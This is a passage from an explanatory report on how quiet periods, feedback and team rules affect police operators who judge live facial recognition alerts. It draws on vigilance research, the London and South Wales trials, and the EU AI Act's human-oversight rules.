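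Some of this drift may have been sensible. In the first experiment, only three of the 40 pairs in each block were mismatches, and the students knew in advance that mismatches would be less common, so answering "same person" more often was likely to make them right more often. The averages imply that they got about 27 pairs right in the first block and 32 in the last. But the students in the 2015 and 2016 experiments also drifted, even though half of their pairs were mismatches, so a reasonable response to rare mismatches cannot fully explain the drift.

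### Long matching and long waiting

The main objection to applying these results to quiet shifts is that the students never had to wait. A new pair appeared every few seconds, and apart from the breaks in the 2015 experiment, they worked straight through. An operator who receives two alerts in five hours makes only two comparisons. If the drift comes from making one comparison after another, it should be worst on busy shifts, and a quiet shift should protect an operator from it.

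Alenezi and colleagues concluded that mental fatigue alone does not explain the drift, though they were cautious because each group had only 25 people. A tired person should recover at least a little after resting, but they found no significant difference in c between the blocks just before the breaks and the blocks just after. By the end of the session, students were getting about one minute of rest for every two minutes of work. Two years later, Fysh and Bindemann still described the cause as unclear. The results would apply more readily to surveillance operators if fatigue were the cause, since watching a screen for hours is also tiring.

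Those five-minute breaks are also the closest thing in these experiments to a lull, and students did not come back from them readier to say "same person". Students who changed booths did become readier to say it, with their average criterion (c) falling from −0.25 in the block before a move to −0.37 in the block after. That is a bigger step than the gradual drift would produce, since c fell by only 0.24 over the 15 blocks between the first move and the fourth, or less than 0.02 a block. But the difference between breaks and moves may be chance, because there were few students and it would be strange for an interruption of less than a minute to have an effect that a five-minute rest did not. Neither interruption directly tests the effect of quiet hours, because students reading a magazine or walking to another booth were not watching for an alert.

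The officers in London rejected more alerts as the trials went on, the opposite of the change in the Kent students. The officers made few decisions, spread over more than seven months, and often found out how a stop had ended. Unlike the students, they were also judging matches that a computer had proposed. These differences make it hard to predict from laboratory results how an operator's criterion will change, even over a busy shift.

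### When true matches become rare

Operators might also accept too many matches because true ones have become rare. Levari and colleagues (2018) showed people a long series of dots ranging from purple to blue and asked which were blue. As blue dots became less common, people began to call dots blue that they would earlier have called purple. Similarly, when threatening faces became rare, people started to judge neutral ones as threatening. In what the researchers called *prevalence-induced concept change*, people widen a category when they see fewer examples of it. This happened even when the researchers warned participants about it and paid them to resist it.

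This bias would be troublesome in a control room because it could affect operators who are neither bored nor tired, and if warnings and payment do not stop it, a reminder at the start of the shift probably won't either. An operator who had seen no convincing match all day might count a moderate resemblance as one, much as the participants came to count purple dots as blue.

Prevalence is the share of examined cases that are real targets, and a lull does not necessarily reduce it. If the software raises two alerts in an afternoon and both are correct, prevalence is 100 per cent even though alerts are rare. If it raises forty and two are correct, the operator is busy but prevalence is only 5 per cent. If low prevalence makes operators accept weaker matches, they should therefore be most likely to do so on a busy shift full of wrong matches, such as the 2017 football final in Cardiff. Operators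 there rejected almost every alert, which hardly suggests that a shortage of true matches had made them eager to accept one. This does not disprove the idea, since nobody knows how many alerts they would have accepted if more had been correct.

The effect could apply to a lull if operators judge passers-by as well as alerts. An operator who watches the camera feed with a few wanted faces in mind sees thousands of people who are not on the list, and may begin to notice slight resemblances. The operator's idea of a match would then already be broader when an alert arrived. However, people in Levari's experiments judged dots and single faces using categories such as "blue" or "threatening", which have no sharp boundary, whereas two photographs either show the same person or they don't. A similar shift could still occur when operators are unsure whether two photographs match, but this would need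 testing with pairs of faces.

Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. When targets are rare, people usually miss more of them and raise fewer false alarms, according to *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of judgements about skin lesions. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of how people tell cancerous cells from normal ones, describes Levari's finding as the opposite of this usual result and notes that feedback can affect which of the two appears.

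An experiment on operators would have to vary the number of alerts separately from prevalence, the share of alerts that are correct. One group might receive two alerts in five hours and another 20, with half of each group's alerts correct. A difference in response criterion (c) between these groups could not come from prevalence. Other groups could receive the same number of alerts with fewer correct ones, to test whether operators accept weaker matches when true ones are rarer but the waiting time is the same.

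## The view that quiet hours make operators miss or dismiss a match

A quiet shift could also make operators act on too few alerts. An operator whose attention has wandered may notice an alert late or not at all, and one who no longer expects anything important may glance at the two faces and dismiss a correct match. In the London records, officers accepted eight of the nine alerts that followed long gaps, which gives little sign of this problem, but nine alerts are far too few to rule it out. The case for it comes from laboratory research, in which psychologists have studied for more than 75 years how well people watch for rare signals.

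### Mackworth's clock test

Norman Mackworth devised his clock test after the Royal Air Force asked him to study the radar operators who were missing submarines. The test, which See describes, simulated a radar display. For two hours, participants watched a black pointer move round a blank clock face in steps of 0.3 inches, one every second. Occasionally the pointer jumped 0.6 inches instead, and they had to press a key when they noticed. The number of double jumps they caught fell sharply from the first half-hour to the second, and more gradually after that.

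The participants could still do the task. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of this research, that a telephone call, a half-hour break, or telling participants how well they were doing could reduce or remove the decline. Urging them to pay special attention had no effect. In another early experiment, people responded more and more slowly to signals over 40 to 50 minutes, then sped up again after an interruption.

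Mackworth's two-hour sessions were about as long as the longest gaps between alerts in London, but his participants were much busier than an operator is during such a gap. The pointer moved 7,200 times in a session, and participants had to check every movement.

### Why people detect fewer signals

Someone who catches fewer double jumps may have become worse at telling them from single ones (a lower d′, in signal detection terms), may want more evidence before pressing the key (a higher c), or may have stopped paying attention.

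The first researchers to measure this disagreed about whether people on a long watch miss signals or dismiss them. In 1963 Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that people become more reluctant to report a signal. In the same year Jane Mackworth and Taylor asked people to spot brief pauses in a moving clock hand, and found that d′, a measure of sensitivity to the signal, fell. According to Klein and Feltmate, a review of studies had found by the late 1970s that the criterion for reporting a signal almost always became stricter, while sensitivity fell less often and by about 20 per cent.

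Operators may adopt the stricter criterion because they come to expect fewer signals. Gawron notes that trainees usually see many signals in a short time, so they start work expecting many more than they will get. As a watch goes on, they learn how rare signals are and so respond less often. She also describes a "vicious circle", in which people judge how common signals are by how often they say yes. Each weak signal they miss makes signals seem rarer, so they demand more evidence. If people start out expecting too many signals, part of the decline in detections comes from correcting that expectation.

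The evidence for a loss of sensitivity grew stronger in 1995, when See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. Sensitivity fell in most of them, with an average effect size of 0.71. It also fell in slow tasks where people could see everything they needed to compare. This matters for operators, whose alerts are infrequent and show both faces on the screen, because Raja Parasuraman had earlier concluded that sensitivity fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. The average effect in the slow tasks was 0.91 for physical signals such as a change in brightness, although that figure came from only seven conditions.

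Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) argued that many of these losses were measurement errors. A stricter criterion should reduce both hits and false alarms, but people make almost no false alarms in an easy task, so a researcher sees only the hits fall. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) makes the same criticism of current research.

Suppose, for example, that a participant with a true d′ of 3.5 detects 82 per cent of signals early in a watch and responds by mistake to about one non-signal in 200. Later the participant becomes stricter, detects 69 per cent of signals and responds to about one non-signal in 740. If each period contains 100 non-signals, the participant will probably make no false alarms in either. A researcher who uses a common correction and counts zero as half a false alarm will calculate that d′ fell from about 3.5 to 3.1, although the true value stayed at 3.5.

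Thomson and colleagues tested their argument by asking people to respond to words for four-legged creatures. One group saw these targets among words for everyday objects. For a second group, some of the other words named creatures without four legs, which were easier to mistake for targets and appeared as often as the targets. Both groups seemed to lose sensitivity when the researchers counted every response. But when they compared only the targets with the similar words, sensitivity did not fall, though the criterion still became stricter. Klein and Feltmate accept that a floor on false alarms can make sensitivity seem to fall when it hasn't, but they agree with critics who say that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the earlier research.

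McCarley and Yamani (2021) separated the explanations by plotting how often people responded to signals of different strengths, early and late in a watch. If people become worse at telling signals from noise, the curve gets flatter. If they demand more evidence, it shifts sideways, and if their attention lapses, they miss even the strongest signals. They found all three changes. But when other researchers applied the same method to a larger dataset from a different task, they found lapses where an earlier analysis had found that people became worse at telling signals from noise.

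A stricter criterion is therefore the best supported of the three explanations, and lapses probably contribute too. Researchers still disagree about whether sensitivity also falls, partly because, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025) points out, many of them report only hit rates or reaction times.

### What each explanation implies for an alert

These experiments did not test people on facial recognition alerts, but the table shows how each change would affect an operator's decisions. It uses the same invented operator as before, who accepts 84 per cent of true matches and 16 per cent of wrong ones. Each result is for a lull that causes only one change, and the size of that change is also invented.

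| Condition | True matches accepted | Wrong matches accepted | Measured d′ | Measured c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lull | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Sensitivity falls | 77% | 23% | 1.5 | 0 |
| Criterion becomes stricter | 69% | 7% | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Operator ignores one alert in five | 67% | 13% | 1.6 | +0.35 |

An operator who only loses sensitivity lets more wanted people go but also sends officers after more strangers. A force that counted only wrong stops might conclude that the operator had become too eager rather than too cautious. The view that operators miss or dismiss alerts requires them to accept fewer matches, both correct and false, as they would with a stricter criterion or lapses of attention.

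Lapses are easy to mistake for a change in judgement. In the last row, the operator judges four alerts in five as well as before and doesn't respond to the fifth, but the calculation gives both a lower d′ and a stricter criterion. The difference matters because a louder alert might help an operator who is looking at a phone, but wouldn't help one who has looked at the faces and wants more proof.

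### When the target is rare

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they have plenty of time to look. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked 12 people to look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. The participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in 100 did. The images stayed on the screen, so the misses were not caused by participants looking away at the wrong moment.

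When targets are rare, people miss more of them mainly because they require more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The criterion for reporting a target was on average 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets appeared in 1 to 30 per cent of cases than when they appeared in about half, while sensitivity did not change reliably. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true shift may be smaller, but the direction was consistent. Radiologists, like people without medical training, miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

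People can be much worse at spotting the rarest targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 per cent of the items appearing more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those appearing less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

Some of this shift is reasonable. If one case in 100 contains a target and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, then under the formula for the best criterion, people should say yes only when the evidence is at least 99 times as likely with a target as without one. The shift becomes a problem when missing a target is much worse than a false alarm, as it is with a tumour or a gun.

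When people compare faces, the effect can cause either kind of mistake. At a passport desk, mismatches between face and photograph are rare because nearly everyone carries their own passport. Papesh and Goldinger (2014) found that people miss more mismatches, and so would accept more impostors, when mismatches are rare. Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020) studied fake identity cards in *You shall not pass* and explain the errors the same way: as mismatches become rarer, people need less evidence to decide that two faces match.

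A similar effect occurs in fingerprint comparison. In *The prevalence effect in fingerprint identification*, Growns and Kukucka had 287 people judge 100 pairs of prints and varied how many matched. The proportion of matches affected both misses and false alarms. Dunn, Helm and colleagues (2022) note in *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees* that when most pairs match, people more often call a non-matching pair a match, which could implicate an innocent person.

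The same effect could make facial recognition operators too strict or too lenient, depending on whether they have learned to expect false or correct alerts. In the London trials, most of the people whose identity officers checked had been wrongly matched. An operator used to such results would tend to demand more evidence and might dismiss a correct match. An operator used to deployments like the one in Ilford, where every alert was correct, would be in much the same position as a passport officer and might accept a lookalike.

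A quiet period doesn't determine which of these will happen, because rare alerts are not necessarily wrong. But an operator could easily confuse rarity with error, and reason that nobody of interest is around today, so the alert is probably another mistake.

### What operators learn from their mistakes

When targets are rare, people in some experiments become stricter about what they count as a target, while in others, such as Levari's with blue and purple dots, they start to count more things as targets. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, found that the difference can depend on whether people learn if each answer was right.

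Their participants judged whether dots were blue, 600 times with feedback after every answer and 600 times without. Half of the first 200 dots in each set came from the blue end of the range, and then, without warning, the proportion fell to one in ten. The 51 people in the analysis became less willing to call a dot blue when they had feedback and more willing when they did not. A second experiment, with shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, gave similar results, except that people who had worked with feedback first kept their stricter standard after the feedback stopped.

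Lyu and colleagues think that people who get feedback track their errors, while people who don't can track only how often they say yes. Suppose the invented operator judges 100 alerts, accepting 84 per cent of true matches and 16 per cent of wrong ones. If half of the alerts are correct, the operator says "match" 50 times, with eight misses and eight wrong acceptances. If only ten are correct, the same standard produces about two misses and 14 wrong acceptances. An operator who learns of every mistake will see that nearly all of them are wrong acceptances and will become stricter. An operator who learns of none will notice only that they now say "match" about 23 times instead of 50, may suspect that they are being too cautious, and will start to accept weaker matches.

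Later work supports the first half of this explanation better than the second. Caruso and colleagues found that people shifted further towards strictness when they got feedback after every answer than when they got none. They also cite an experiment on matching unfamiliar faces in which rarity affected people's decisions only when they had feedback. Without feedback, people looking for road hazards or cancerous blood cells did not reliably shift in either direction. Withholding feedback may therefore prevent people from becoming too strict without making them too lenient.

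These experiments did not test the one-sided feedback that police operators get. They usually find out whether a match was right if they accept it and officers reach the person, but not if they reject it. In the example with ten correct alerts, the operator would learn of about eight correct acceptances and 14 wrong ones, but not of the two misses.

If operators respond to this kind of feedback as people respond to full feedback, a run of wrong stops should make them stricter. The London trials fit that pattern, because officers began to reject alerts only after several wrong stops. But the officers had other reasons to change, including growing confidence in their own judgement, and people generally learn to ignore alarms that are often false. Where most stops turn out to be correct, as in Ilford, the feedback would give operators little reason to become stricter.

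One-sided feedback also makes it harder to correct operators who are too strict. An operator who accepts too many matches soon hears that the wrong people were stopped, but one who rejects too many hears nothing and has no reason to change. Gawron lists feedback on the number of missed signals and false alarms among the ways to reduce the vigilance decrement, but for ordinary alerts a force can report only the false alarms. To report misses as well, it would need to plant volunteers, as the London force did with its blue list.

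It is hard to say how strongly partial feedback would affect operators. Lyu and colleagues list delayed and incomplete feedback as questions for future experiments. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable effect from feedback that came only after a block of trials, but all of that evidence came from one publication. Police feedback differs from both because it usually arrives within minutes and concerns one person who the operator has just decided should be stopped.

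### Noticing an alert and judging it

Vigilance research is hard to apply to facial recognition mainly because the software does most of the detection. Mackworth's participants had to catch a brief double jump, whereas an operator receives an alert that can bleep and leave both faces on the screen. According to Klein and Feltmate, Broadbent concluded in 1971 that people do not detect fewer signals over time when the signals stay in view. The vigilance decrement applies more directly to staff who watch ordinary CCTV and have to spot incidents themselves.

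An alert might undo some of the effects of the lull, much as a telephone call restored the performance of Mackworth's participants. But the call came before the signals they had to detect, whereas an operator has to start deciding as soon as the alert arrives. If the matched person will reach the officers within seconds, the operator has to recover quickly to decide in time.

The research on rare targets is more relevant to judgement, because people miss rare targets even in plain view and make mistakes about pairs of faces or fingerprints in front of them. But Wolfe's and Papesh's participants made these difficult judgements on one case after another, without long waits, and the experiments varied how many of the cases were targets. Mackworth's participants did keep a long watch, but they only had to notice a signal. Neither kind of experiment measured how someone judges a clearly announced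 match after hours without one.

A lull could cause a miss even if it did not impair the operator's judgement. People respond more slowly as a watch goes on, and may be distracted for much of it, as the drone supervisors in Hart's study were. An operator who takes ten seconds to look up from a phone may judge the match correctly, but the person may already have walked past the officers and into the crowd.

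## The view that the organisation of the room decides

On this view, working arrangements matter more than whether the operator is bored or alert. If an operator takes ten seconds to look up from a phone, officers standing under the cameras will already have missed the matched person, but if they are waiting at the far end of the street, the operator still has time to compare the two faces. An operator with only a few seconds, a radio that doesn't work and colleagues who stop people when in doubt may send officers after a weak match as readily on a busy shift as on a quiet one.

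### The "presumption to intervene"

Fussey and Murray concluded that the London officers worked with an unwritten "presumption to intervene". They inferred this because, when officers were unsure or had not finished deciding, somebody usually went after the person anyway. Several habits and constraints combined to produce this pattern.

At Stratford, the street officers stood directly beneath the cameras or a few metres behind them. This left operators only seconds to judge a match, and Fussey and colleagues argue that such closeness may also "invite" an intervention. Because most of the matches that officers checked were wrong, Fussey and Murray recommend giving operators as much time as possible, even if that makes it harder for officers to catch people.

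Equipment failures used up more of that time. On 17 December 2018 in Soho, the radio in the van and the tablets on the street both failed while an operator was trying to pass on a match. He leaned out of the van to try the radio again, then ran after the man, who had already walked almost the length of Leicester Square. The match was wrong, and a longer look at the images would probably have revealed it, because the person on the watchlist had moles that the passer-by did not and eyes of a different colour from his.

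Officers in the van also sometimes radioed a description to colleagues on the street while they were still discussing the match. This was sensible because their colleagues could start looking before the person disappeared, and the officers in the van had more time to think. But every time they did this, their colleagues tried to stop the person, even when the officers in the van eventually decided that the match was not credible. Fussey and Murray suggest making it clearer whether officers who receive such a message should watch the person or stop them.

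According to Fussey and colleagues, every disagreement among officers in London about a match also ended in a decision to intervene. On 14 February 2019 in Romford, officers in the van could not agree about a woman the system had matched, and they asked the street team to stop her. They settled on a policy that day of intervening whenever opinion was split. The street team lost the woman in the crowd, and the officers in the van later decided that she was not the person on the watchlist.

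### Street officers with their own alerts

In Romford, street officers carried phone-sized devices that received each alert at the same time as the van. Unlike the van's screen, the devices had no threshold, so they also listed lower-scoring people on the watchlist, with the highest score at the top.

The force meant the devices to help officers find the right person and to provide a second check after the van had accepted a match, but officers used them to act without the van. On 14 February they made the decisive choice to stop five people, two of whom were on the watchlist. One of the other three was a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. Five plainclothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists into a side street, and he was visibly distressed.

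Fussey and Murray report that street officers often overruled the operators in the van when they rejected a match, but never when they accepted one. "Overruled" is too strong for some of these cases. The operators rejected the boy's match only after officers had stopped him, and they were too busy to deal with one of the other wrong matches. In the clearest case of officers acting against a rejection, the person they stopped was wanted. The records also can't show when street officers decided against a stop, because if an officer looked at a handheld device and let someone walk past, the operators' rejection would be the only decision on file.

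Street officers also had few chances to reject a match that operators in the van had accepted. The operators accepted ten matches over the two days in Romford, but in two cases the officers' handheld devices were faulty or the alert never reached the officers. They could therefore have checked at most eight matches. Four of those were wrong, and officers stopped all four people.

### How a rule for split opinions changes the result

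A rule for settling disagreements can make a team much more likely to act on a match without changing anyone's judgement. Suppose that two operators each accept 84 per cent of true matches and 16 per cent of wrong ones, like the invented operator in earlier examples, and judge every alert independently. The table compares one such operator with a pair working under two rules.

| Who must accept the match | True matches that lead to a stop | Wrong matches that lead to a stop | d′ | c |
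|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operator alone | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0 |
| Both operators | 71% | 3% | 2.5 | +0.70 |
| Either operator | 97% | 29% | 2.5 | −0.70 |

London's policy on split opinions was the "either" rule. In this example, officers go after ten times as many wrongly matched people under that rule as under the "both" rule, with the same two operators looking at the same faces. The gain in sensitivity would be smaller in real life, because a lookalike who fools one operator is likely to fool the other.

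Someone who saw only the stops might conclude that operators under the "either" rule had become too eager. Any study of quiet periods would therefore have to record what each operator thought before the team decided. Otherwise, a force that changed its rule between two deployments could mistake the effect of the new rule for the effect of a lull.

### Whether more time would have helped

If officers made doubtful stops because they were short of time, a longer look should have changed their minds, and in four London cases it did. A review after the Leicester Square stop found the differences between the faces. In the other Soho case, one officer began to doubt a match after a colleague had left to stop the man. In Romford, officers twice rejected a match after losing track of the person.

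The extra time made officers more sceptical, but not clearly more accurate. The man the doubting officer in Soho would have let go was on the watchlist. The Leicester Square review's rejection of a match is the only one that an identity check supports, and the reviewers may already have known that the stop was a mistake. Nobody knows who the two people lost in Romford were. Deciding that a match was wrong is also easier when the person has already got away.

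Haste alone does not seem to push people towards saying "match". The students Bindemann and colleagues tested accepted fewer true matches when they were most rushed, though their drift towards answering "same person" explains some of that. Officers in London who were short of time tended to go after the person, probably because they could correct a wrong stop with an identity check but could not bring back someone who had walked away.

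The arrangements do not explain everything in the London records. Officers began to reject alerts partway through the trials, although the threshold stayed the same and the radios often worked badly. Either their judgement or the matches must have changed. A presumption that applied all day also cannot explain why officers accepted a larger share of matches after long gaps, if that difference was real.

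The single alert in ten hours at Stratford doesn't show whether the wait or the organisation of the room matters more, because the wait was very long and officers were also posted close to the cameras. Both could easily contribute, since a bored operator may be more likely to trigger a stop in a team where one person's "yes" is enough.

### South Wales

Davies, Innes and Dawson (2018), in *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition*, studied the other large British trial, which ran from May 2017 to March 2018. They watched officers at work, analysed the system's output and the operators' logbooks, and surveyed operators after the first big event. Their evidence separates whether an operator accepts a match from whether anyone then stops the person, which were hard to tell apart in London.

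Operators who accepted a match often had nobody to send. The teams meant to make the stops were called away to other work or sat inside the vans in bad weather, and some deployments had no team. At a boxing event in Cardiff in October 2017, officers in one van saw a convincing match, got out and made an arrest. At another site that day, an operator also judged a match credible and wanted officers to check the woman's identity, but no team was available.

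The force normally put two operators in each van, but Davies and colleagues saw one operator become the main decision-maker while others contributed little, and civilian staff often deferred to police officers. Before the Champions League final in 2017, an engineer from the software supplier trained the operators in sessions of about three hours. The force gave no formal training to people who joined later, so they learned from colleagues.

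Trainers told operators to judge the faces and disregard the similarity score. According to Fussey and colleagues, operators still read high scores aloud, and the scores seemed to influence them. At the later rugby matches, operators accepted a larger share of high-scoring alerts than of low-scoring ones. As in London, this may only be because the high-scoring pairs looked more alike.

The force also had some control over how long operators waited between alerts. It raised the threshold from 0.55 to 0.60 after the football final. At the next event, an Elvis festival in Porthcawl, the system produced only 18 alerts in two days. The force thought this was too few and lowered the threshold to 0.57, then raised it later to 0.59. Lulls therefore depend partly on a setting the force chooses, which also affects how many of the alerts are correct.

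At three rugby internationals in early 2018, operators accepted 22 of 48 alerts. Five of the accepted alerts led to arrests and seven to stops of the wrong person. For the other ten, the outcome in the logbooks is unclear or blank. Officers in South Wales therefore stopped the wrong person in seven of the 12 cases with a known result (58 per cent), compared with 14 of 22 (64 per cent) in London. The share of wrong stops was similar even though disagreements in South Wales did not always end in a stop. The numbers are small, and the two forces used different thresholds and watchlists, but nothing in the comparison suggests that dropping the "either" rule would be enough to prevent wrong stops.

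State of mind affected operators' decisions in South Wales, but not in the way the boredom explanation predicts. One operator became visibly frustrated because his van was getting no correct alerts while colleagues elsewhere in the city were making arrests. Fussey and colleagues report that he came to trust the alerts less. The bored operators at the football final rejected almost every alert.

### Bored operators who rarely sent anyone

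Researchers had described boredom in camera control rooms long before police used facial recognition. Fussey and Murray cite two books on the subject, Clive Norris and Gary Armstrong's *The Maximum Surveillance Society* (1999) and Michael McCahill's *The Surveillance Web* (2002). In a 2004 study of a British control room, the sociologist Gavin Smith also found bored operators looking for ways to pass the time.

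Norris and Armstrong spent nearly 600 hours in control rooms where staff watched ordinary CCTV. On 45 occasions, or about once every 13 hours, somebody was sent to the scene because of what an operator had noticed. There were 12 arrests. In the London facial recognition trials, officers tried to stop somebody about once every two hours.

The CCTV studies count against the idea that boredom alone makes people intervene, because bored operators in those rooms did not constantly send officers out. The studies don't show whether boredom would make the difference for a facial recognition operator, who gets a name, a reason to act and a team waiting outside. The CCTV operators had to find their own suspects on the screen, and civilian staff could ask the police to attend but not order them to.

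### The police position

Police forces describe an alert as a prompt for a trained officer, who decides whether to act on it. At London briefings, Fussey and Murray heard the standard wording that "the generation of an alert is never treated as a sole indication" of a correct match. Officers who stopped someone were to explain that the system had produced an alert and ask for the person's name, so that they could check both the person's identity and the alert's accuracy.

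On this account, when officers stop the wrong person, check a document and let them go, the last safeguard has worked. South Wales Police made a similar point in a statement published by Statewatch (2018), a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe. The force said that none of its interventions after false alerts had led to an arrest, and that no member of the public had complained. Davies and colleagues describe the encounters they saw as almost always amicable. Officers sometimes invited people they had wrongly stopped into the van to see the match.

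The weakness in this position is that the decisive check comes after the stop. The rule that an alert is never enough protects people from a wrong identification, but the schoolboy in Romford had already been surrounded by the time anyone checked who he was. An identity check can also lead to an arrest that has nothing to do with the match. In Soho, officers stopped a wrongly matched person, then arrested them because a fingerprint scan showed they were wanted for an offence unrelated to the watchlist. Whether someone finds the police account persuasive will depend on whether they regard a brief stop as a minor inconvenience or as a harm that calls for earlier checking.

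It also matters whether officers on the street follow the instructions given at a briefing. More than one senior London officer told the researchers that the force's culture made it difficult for senior ranks to tell uniformed officers how to act there. The force had some "super-recognisers", officers who are unusually good at matching faces, but posted them on the street rather than at the screens, where the main judgement was supposed to be made. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022) found that British police deployments did not follow many known practices for using such systems safely and ethically.

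### A second reviewer

A second reviewer can help only if a "no" from either person is enough to prevent the stop, and if the second forms an opinion without simply following the first. In the invented example, two independent operators who must both accept a match let through 3 per cent of wrong matches. If the second operator hears that the first has said "yes" and, half of the time, goes along with it without really looking, the pair would let through 9 per cent. If the second always went along, they would let through 16 per cent, the same as one operator alone.

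Using independent reviewers also reduces the share of true matches that lead to a stop from 84 to 71 per cent, so operators would fail to stop 13 more of every 100 wanted people the system correctly matched. A force might accept that when the watchlist contains minor offenders and refuse it when looking for someone with a gun. Two operators at separate screens could answer at the same time, so the second opinion need not add much delay.

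Neither British trial tested this arrangement, and street officers in Romford could act before staff in the van had replied. The Home Office's procedure for ports requires two people to accept a match, but the immigration officer sees only matches that a police officer has already accepted, and so knows the first decision.

### Rotation and watching first

Rotating operators between the screen and other duties would shorten the time each person spends waiting, which might help if boredom or wandering attention is the problem. Davies and colleagues worried that staring at faces for a long shift in a confined space might tire operators or make them "face blind", but they did not test rotation. In the Kent experiments, breaks did not stop students from drifting towards answering "same person", but those students had been matching faces continuously, not waiting for hours.

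Rotating operators would not fix a failed radio or change a rule that favours stopping. If arrangements like these are the main cause of doubtful stops, a fresh operator would make much the same decisions as a tired one.

Watching a matched person before stopping them addresses the lack of time more directly. Early in the London trials, people raised the possibility of doing this discreetly while operators in the van were still deciding. Officers would keep the person in sight after the first radio message and approach only after a second. They would still get an early description, but it would not be an order to stop someone.

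A rule that officers watch people before stopping them would need enough officers to follow them, and some wanted people would escape. Officers would also secretly follow innocent passers-by, if only for a minute. The extra time is useful only if somebody uses it to reconsider the match. The search for the wrongly matched woman at Stratford gave the operators longer to compare the faces, but officers still stopped her, and neither published account mentions a second look. London officers discussed watching first as an option, but Fussey and Murray report no trial of it.

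### What the law requires

British law has concentrated on ensuring that a person takes part in the decision. At the time of the London trials, section 49 of the Data Protection Act 2018 barred police from taking a significant decision about someone solely by automated means, unless another law allowed it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that section with rules that depend on whether there was "meaningful human involvement". An operator who approves every alert without looking would presumably fail that test, but it is less clear whether one who looks for three seconds and is inclined to agree with the computer would pass.

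Police policies fill in some of the detail, but the procedure for ports is the only British one described so far that requires two people to agree. The Home Office began consulting on a dedicated legal framework for facial recognition in December 2025.

The European Union has gone further, at least in law. *Article 14* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. It names automation bias as a tendency that overseers should be able to remain aware of. The European Commission's official plain-language summary, also titled *Article 14*, describes this as awareness of over-reliance on AI outputs.

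The article adds a safeguard for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. In the text reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, nobody may act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This "both" rule would prohibit London's policy on split opinions, and probably also the practice of sending officers after someone while the people in the van were still deciding.

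The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. Most of the stops described here took place in those settings, so a member state could exempt its police from the rule that would matter most to them. The article also does not bind British police forces.

It is also unclear how independent the two people have to be. The Act's preamble, reproduced by another law firm, Mishcon de Reya, allows one of them to be the system's operator. It adds that the checks should not cause unnecessary delay, and that having the system log each verification automatically could be enough. Two officers at the same screen might therefore meet the requirement, even if the second has just heard the first say "yes".

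Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the category of high-risk systems that includes remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* describes a separate restriction: police may use live facial recognition in public places only where strictly necessary for listed purposes, such as finding missing people, preventing an imminent threat to life or locating people suspected of certain crimes.

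Nobody has tested whether the two-person rule reduces wrong stops in live facial recognition, but the logs mentioned in the preamble could make a test possible. If each reviewer had to record an answer before hearing the other's, a force could count how often its operators disagree and whether they disagree less after a quiet afternoon. Neither the London nor the South Wales evaluation includes such a count.

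## What experiments with video-monitoring operators show

Field records make it hard to tell whether a lull changed the operators or whether the matches, radios and rules differed from one day to the next. In an experiment, everyone can watch the same footage, and the researcher knows when each event happens. Psychologists have used experiments to test whether camera operators get worse as a watch goes on, and several groups have built tools meant to help them. Most of this work concerns ordinary CCTV, so it is better evidence of how operators notice events than of how they judge matches.

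### Ninety minutes in a diamond plant

Donald, Donald and Thatcher tested 42 full-time CCTV operators and found no vigilance decrement in the group as a whole (*Work exposure and vigilance decrements in closed circuit television surveillance*, 2015). Donald's thesis, *Optimal Characteristics of Inserted Graphic Objects in Stimulating CCTV Operator Vigilance*, describes the same experiment in more detail.

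The operators came from six organisations in South Africa. They watched a 90-minute video of a diamond-processing plant, combining real footage with acted scenes, and looked for four behaviours associated with theft: picking something up, kicking it, flicking it with a broom, and pressing it into the sole of a shoe by swivelling the foot. The video contained 18 instances of these behaviours, six in each half-hour, and none lasted more than two seconds. Participants named each one aloud as they saw it, and an assistant wrote down the time. They had no breaks and no automated help.

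On average, the operators detected 3.5 behaviours in the first half-hour, 2.9 in the second and 3.6 in the third, and these differences were not statistically significant. Over the whole video, they detected an average of ten of the 18 behaviours, or 55 per cent. They also reported an average of nearly 16 behaviours that hadn't happened, so more than half of their reports were wrong.

The researchers then tested 31 students who had never done CCTV work. They also divided the operators by the kind of surveillance their organisations did: 29 "specialists" worked where staff searched the picture for small, quick actions, and 13 "generalists" worked where staff relied heavily on alarms. The table gives each group's averages for the three half-hours in order.

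| Group | Behaviours detected, out of six | Total detected, out of 18 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 specialists | 3.5, 3.2, 4.1 | 10.8 | 5.2, 3.8, 4.5 |
| 13 generalists | 3.5, 2.2, 2.4 | 8.0 | 10.0, 5.8, 5.1 |
| 31 students | 3.1, 2.1, 2.5 | 7.7 | 2.6, 2.1, 2.0 |

Overall, the 73 people detected 50 per cent of the behaviours. The generalists and the students got worse after the first half-hour and did not recover significantly. The specialists performed steadily for an hour and then improved.

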